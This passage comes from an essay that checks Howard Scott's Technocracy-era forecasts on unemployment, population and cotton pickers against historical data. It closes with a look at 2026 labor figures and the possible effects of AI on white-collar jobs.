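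Economists later accepted part of Scott's argument. According to Gregory Woirol's 1996 history of the debate, which EconoSpeak quotes, theorists in the mid to late 1940s agreed that no automatic mechanism guaranteed work for people displaced by technology. By then, however, the war had brought full employment, and economists following John Maynard Keynes believed that governments could maintain it by managing demand. This undercut the technocrats' conclusion that the lost jobs would never be replaced, though their criticism of the older theory was fair.

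### What "permanent" meant

Scott called unemployment "chronic and permanent" in a radio address in October 1935. He meant that nothing could cure it while people depended on wages and prices for their share of the goods. He never thought that idleness had to mean poverty. Corey, in *The Economics of Technology*, a chapter of the same 1934 book, argued instead that technological unemployment becomes permanent only if production expands too slowly or working hours do not fall in line with productivity. Corey saw capitalism as the obstacle, and the *Virginia Quarterly* reviewer thought that it was Scott's real target too. Scott disagreed. He said that Soviet Russia had kept the Price System under different managers, because it still used money and sold interest-bearing bonds.

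In the Technate, the engineer-run continental economy Scott wanted instead, the same machines would provide leisure. Citizens would work their 660 hours a year as 165 four-hour days, from the age of 25 to 45. Their lifetime total of 13,200 hours was less than six years' work for a car worker of the 1920s. Anyone able to work who refused would starve. Everybody would receive the same income, before and after retirement, because Scott thought keeping records of who deserved more would take more effort than it was worth.

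He put that income at the equivalent of $20,000 a year, 15 to 18 times the 1929 level, and expected to reach it in 10 to 15 years. Taken literally, this is very implausible. To produce 15 times as much with the same number of workers, each working 660 hours a year instead of about 2,300, output per man-hour would have to rise more than fiftyfold. Scott hoped to get part of the way by running plants around the clock and making goods that lasted much longer, but he gave no calculation that came close to accounting for the rest.

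Scott's belief in the Technate explains why he wanted more unemployment. In May 1936 he told a painters' union in Chicago that "Technocracy only hopes it can throw another 15 million out of work". He described factory-made houses that would need no painters, and advised the members to stop fighting for the right to wear overalls and put the overalls on the machine. He said that argument would never persuade Americans to give up the Price System but hunger would, and that more unemployment would bring the change sooner.

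## Scott's predictions compared with later data

Unemployment never rose by the 15 million that Scott hoped for. It fell in most years after he began forecasting its rise, and by 1943 American employers were short of workers. But his forecast of how many people a recovery would re-employ was close, and he was right that several large kinds of work would shrink.

*Annual Estimates of Unemployment in the United States, 1900-1954* (Lebergott, 1957) gives yearly averages that economists have long treated as standard. The table uses these averages for every forecast about unemployment.

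| Date | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1933 | 20 million unemployed before long | 12.8 million in 1933, then a decline | Wrong |
| 1935–36 | Employment would never regain its peak of 1919 or 1920 | Employment was already higher by 1929 | Wrong |
| October 1935 | A return to 1929 output would re-employ only 5 million | Employment rose 4.4 million by 1937 | Close |
| December 1935 | Federal spending would raise production, and a fall would follow | Recovery to 1937, slump in 1938 | Right |
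| December 1935 | A static population of about 130 million in 1940 | 132 million in 1940, 151 million in 1950 | Right level, wrong trend |
| May 1936 | Two million cotton pickers headed for relief | Machines took over in the 1950s and 1960s, and many pickers found other work | Right about the machine, wrong about the rest |
| May 1936 | Good prospects of 15 million more out of work by 1940 or 1942 | Unemployment fell from 9.0 million in 1936 to 2.7 million in 1942 | Wrong |

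### Unemployment after 1933

In July 1933, Scott said that unemployment was 15 million and would soon reach 20 million. Lebergott's average for that year is 12.83 million, or 24.9 percent of the civilian labor force, the highest in his series. Scott's figure of 15 million was reasonable for the time. Nobody counted the unemployed every month, so the American Federation of Labor and the National Industrial Conference Board, a business research group, estimated unemployment by projecting forward from the 1930 census. The Committee on Economic Security, which drew up the Social Security program, explained that their estimates differed mainly because they disagreed about how many new workers had entered industry since then.

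The number of unemployed Americans eventually exceeded 20 million in April and May 2020, when businesses closed during the COVID-19 pandemic. By then the labor force was three times as large as in 1933, and unemployment fell below 11 million before the end of the year.

Economists disagree about how far unemployment fell in the 1930s because Lebergott, who wanted to measure the lack of regular work, counted people on federal relief projects as unemployed. Darby (1975), in *Three-and-a-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid*, calls this a major conceptual error. He argues that relief workers worked 24 to 40 hours a week at competitive hourly wages and had stopped looking for other jobs, though over a year they earned only about half as much as the average full-time employee. Counting the 3.65 million relief workers in 1936 as employed lowers that year's unemployment rate from 17 percent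 to about 10 percent.

Lebergott's count is the better test of Scott's prediction that private industry would not take people back. But the prediction was wrong on either count, since unemployment fell between 1933 and 1937 by 5.1 million on Lebergott's and by 7.4 million on Darby's.

Both counts leave out people who had some work but wanted more. Lebergott cites a survey of more than 6,000 companies in March 1932, which found 63 percent of employed factory workers on part time. The shortage of work was therefore worse than it appears from the number of unemployed alone. The proportion on part time had fallen to about 20 percent by November 1937, so the shortage was also easing.

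Newspapers attributed more extreme figures to the Technocrats. Hardcastle took a forecast from the *Manchester Guardian* of 27 December 1932 that about 25 million people would be unemployed by 1934. Unemployment averaged 11.3 million that year. The forecast should not count against Scott without evidence that he made it.

In speeches in December 1935, which Technocracy Inc. reprinted, Scott said his group had predicted as early as 1920 or 1921 that a crisis would come around 1930, and had predicted in 1932 that the banks would close by 1 April 1933. The banks did close that March. But Scott was describing both forecasts after the events, and in a newspaper interview in February 1921 he mentioned an approaching crisis without giving a date. He also told an Edmonton audience that Alberta's new premier would be the province's last if he survived his five-year term. The premier won re-election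 in 1940, and others have held the office since.

### The recovery of 1937

Scott's forecast of October 1935 was his most accurate. By current official estimates, the country's total output regained its 1929 level in 1936 and was about 5 percent above it in 1937. Employment, excluding relief workers, rose by 4.4 million, from 41.7 million in 1935 to 46.1 million in 1937. Scott had predicted a rise of five million. Unemployment fell by only 2.9 million because the labor force also grew, so he was slightly too optimistic about the people already out of work.

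Scott was also right that output per man-hour was rising. Almost exactly as many people had regular jobs in 1937 as in 1929, and they produced somewhat more in shorter hours. The labor force grew by six million over the same period, which accounts for nearly all of the rise in unemployment from 1.55 million to 7.7 million.

Two months after that forecast, Scott told a New York audience that Washington would put more than $15 billion into the economy and production would rise. "The more that is pumped in, the greater will be the fall," he added. The fall came in 1937–38, when unemployment rose from 7.7 million to 10.4 million. Darby blames the Federal Reserve, which doubled required bank reserves between August 1936 and May 1937. Other economists put more weight on the sharp cut in the federal deficit in 1937. Both explanations attribute the slump to policies that the government could reverse,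 rather than to a permanent shortage of work. By 1941 regular employment was 4.1 million above its 1929 level.

### Did war and debt save the Price System?

By 1941, however, the country was rearming. Writing for Technocracy Inc. in 1990, Berge argued that war and preparation for war had made possible the debt that "preserved the obsolete Price System". Unemployment figures lend his argument some support. The rate was still 14.6 percent in 1940 and dropped below 5 percent only in 1942, when the government was borrowing heavily and millions of men were in uniform.

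Mass unemployment did not return when war spending stopped, although it should have if that spending was all that kept people employed. Between 1945 and 1947 the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people to about 1.6 million, and federal spending fell by more than 60 percent. Unemployment rose to 3.9 percent in 1946 and was 3.6 percent in 1947.

Those rates make the transition look a little easier than it was. Lebergott points out that many people who lost war jobs, especially women, left the labor force and so did not count as unemployed, even though some of them were drawing unemployment benefits. But others went into construction, trade and other businesses that had been short of workers during the war. People leaving the labor force cannot explain the rise in civilian employment from about 53 million in 1945 to about 57 million in 1947.

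Unemployment was 4 percent in 2000, even though defense spending had fallen from about 14 percent of national output in 1953 to about 3 percent and the federal government was running a surplus. These figures count against the argument a Technocrat could make that the Cold War soon replaced the world war in supporting employment. Debt was still growing because households and businesses were borrowing heavily, but Scott had thought private debt could no longer grow fast enough.

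### Employment and population

Scott's claim about peak employment was already false when he made it. Lebergott's unemployment figures imply that about 40 million people were at work in 1919 and 1920, compared with more than 46 million in 1929. Even in 1935, with ten million unemployed, the number in regular jobs was slightly higher than in 1920. Scott was probably generalizing from railroads, mines, farms and factories, where employment had stagnated or fallen.

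Scott told the Chicago painters in 1936 that employment would "rapidly diminish from year to year", and that within a few years too little labor would be left to justify organizing a union. Union membership more than tripled over the next nine years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), 163.6 million Americans had jobs in November 2026, about four times as many as in 1920.

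A larger population explains much of that increase, so the proportion of people with jobs is a fairer test. Among those aged 16 and over, it was 56.6 percent in 1948, 64.4 percent in 2000 and 59.3 percent in November 2026. The aging of the population explains a good part of the decline since 2000, and the proportion is still higher than in 1948, when few people thought the country was running out of work.

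The population forecast looked accurate for a few years. The 1940 census counted 132 million people, close to Scott's 130 million, and growth in the 1930s had been slow. Many demographers of the time also expected growth to end, though generally later in the century. Then the birth rate rose. By November 2026 the country had 275.8 million civilians aged 16 and over outside institutions, more than twice Scott's limit without counting any children. His argument that business would run out of new customers depended on population growth ending, which did not happen.

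### The cotton pickers

The mechanical cotton picker had the effect Scott expected, but about thirty years later. The Rust brothers built only a few machines in the 1930s, and large-scale production began after the Second World War. Machines harvested less than a tenth of the American crop in 1950, about half in 1960 and nearly all of it by 1970.

By then many of the pickers had gone. The war had created many industrial jobs in northern and western cities, and these paid far better than picking cotton. Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev, in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect* (1986), estimated that rising wages elsewhere accounted for much more of the decline in hand picking than cheaper machines did. On that evidence, growers often bought machines because they were losing workers.

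Many sharecroppers did lose their livelihoods in the 1930s, but because of New Deal policy rather than machines. The government paid landowners to take land out of cotton, and some landowners then evicted tenants they no longer needed. Scott had attacked the government for restricting harvests while people went hungry, but he considered only the machine when he forecast what would happen to cotton pickers.

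### Lost work and new work

Man-hours per unit of output continued to fall. Output per hour in American business outside farming has grown by about 2.1 percent a year since 1947, close to the typical pace of the 1920s. A given quantity of goods and services now takes roughly a fifth of the labor it took in 1947.

Work also disappeared where Scott said it would. More than ten million people worked on American farms in 1929, and between two and three million do now. Railroads employed more than two million people in 1920 and now employ fewer than 200,000, though they carry about three times as much freight. Manufacturing took much longer to decline. Factory employment rose from about 10.7 million in 1929 to a peak of 19.6 million in 1979, and is now between 12 and 13 million. Imports account for part of the loss since 1979. Factories still employ more people than in 1929, but a much smaller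 share of the workforce.

In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor, Caroline Chin and colleagues compared the job titles that the Census Bureau has compiled each decade from people's descriptions of their own work. They estimated that about 60 percent of workers in 2018 were in kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940, such as mental-health counselor or wind turbine technician. Some new titles describe old work that has become more specialized, so the figure does not mean that technology created 60 percent of all jobs. The estimate is still strong evidence against Ackerman's view that new industries would not provide lasting work.

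The same study offers some support for Scott's argument in the period after 1980. Autor and his colleagues used patents to distinguish inventions that take over an occupation's tasks from those that make its workers more useful. They found that the first kind reduced demand for labor more strongly after 1980 than before, while the second kind did not increase it any more strongly than before.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo reached a similar conclusion by another method in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They looked at the share of each industry's income that went to workers. After adjusting for changes in wages and prices, they treated a fall in that share as a sign that machines were taking over tasks and a rise as a sign that workers were gaining new tasks.

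| Period | Effect of automation on labor demand | Effect of new tasks on labor demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | −0.48% a year | +0.47% a year |
| 1987–2017 | −0.70% a year | +0.35% a year |

For forty years after the war, new tasks raised the demand for labor almost exactly as much as automation reduced it. After 1987 automation sped up and new tasks appeared more slowly, which over thirty years left the demand for labor about 10 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. The method is indirect because it relies on workers' share of income, which can also fall when employers gain bargaining power or move work abroad. It also measures labor demand by total wages, so the loss can appear as lower pay without anyone losing a job. With those reservations, the later period resembles what Scott described, but it began half a century after he said it had, and other sources of growth kept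 total wages rising.

Shorter hours absorbed some of the labor that machines saved. A car worker of the 1920s worked about 2,300 hours a year. The average private-sector workweek in November 2026 was 34.4 hours, or just under 1,800 hours a year. At 2,300 hours each, about 128 million people could supply the hours that 163.6 million work today. Going back to the old hours would not necessarily put the other 36 million out of work, because people would earn and spend more, and part of the fall in the average comes from people who prefer part-time jobs. But Scott had denied that an economy could share out work this way while still paying people by the hour. It could, because hourly pay rose enough for people to earn more in less time. Paid holidays also became common, and Lebergott estimated that vacations were ten times as common around 1950 as in 1900.

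### Employment in late 2026

Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, or 6.9 million people, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier. It fell only because the labor force shrank by a million. The number of people with jobs also fell, by about 120,000. Another 5.5 million people wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed, mostly because they had not looked for one recently. Including them raises the rate to about 7 percent, still far below the 25 percent of 1933.

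*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that funds retraining for workers affected by AI and has several AI companies among its partners (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, mainly because employers hired fewer people, and the two organizations name AI as a possible cause. These figures fit Scott's claim that a kind of work can shrink while the economy grows. They do not establish that AI is responsible, since higher interest rates and overhiring after the pandemic could also have slowed hiring, and the size of the gap depends on assuming that the old trend would have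 continued. They are also weak evidence for permanent mass unemployment, because the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period. Even if the missing jobs meant another 1.5 million unemployed people missing from the official count, the unemployment rate would be only about 4.9 percent.
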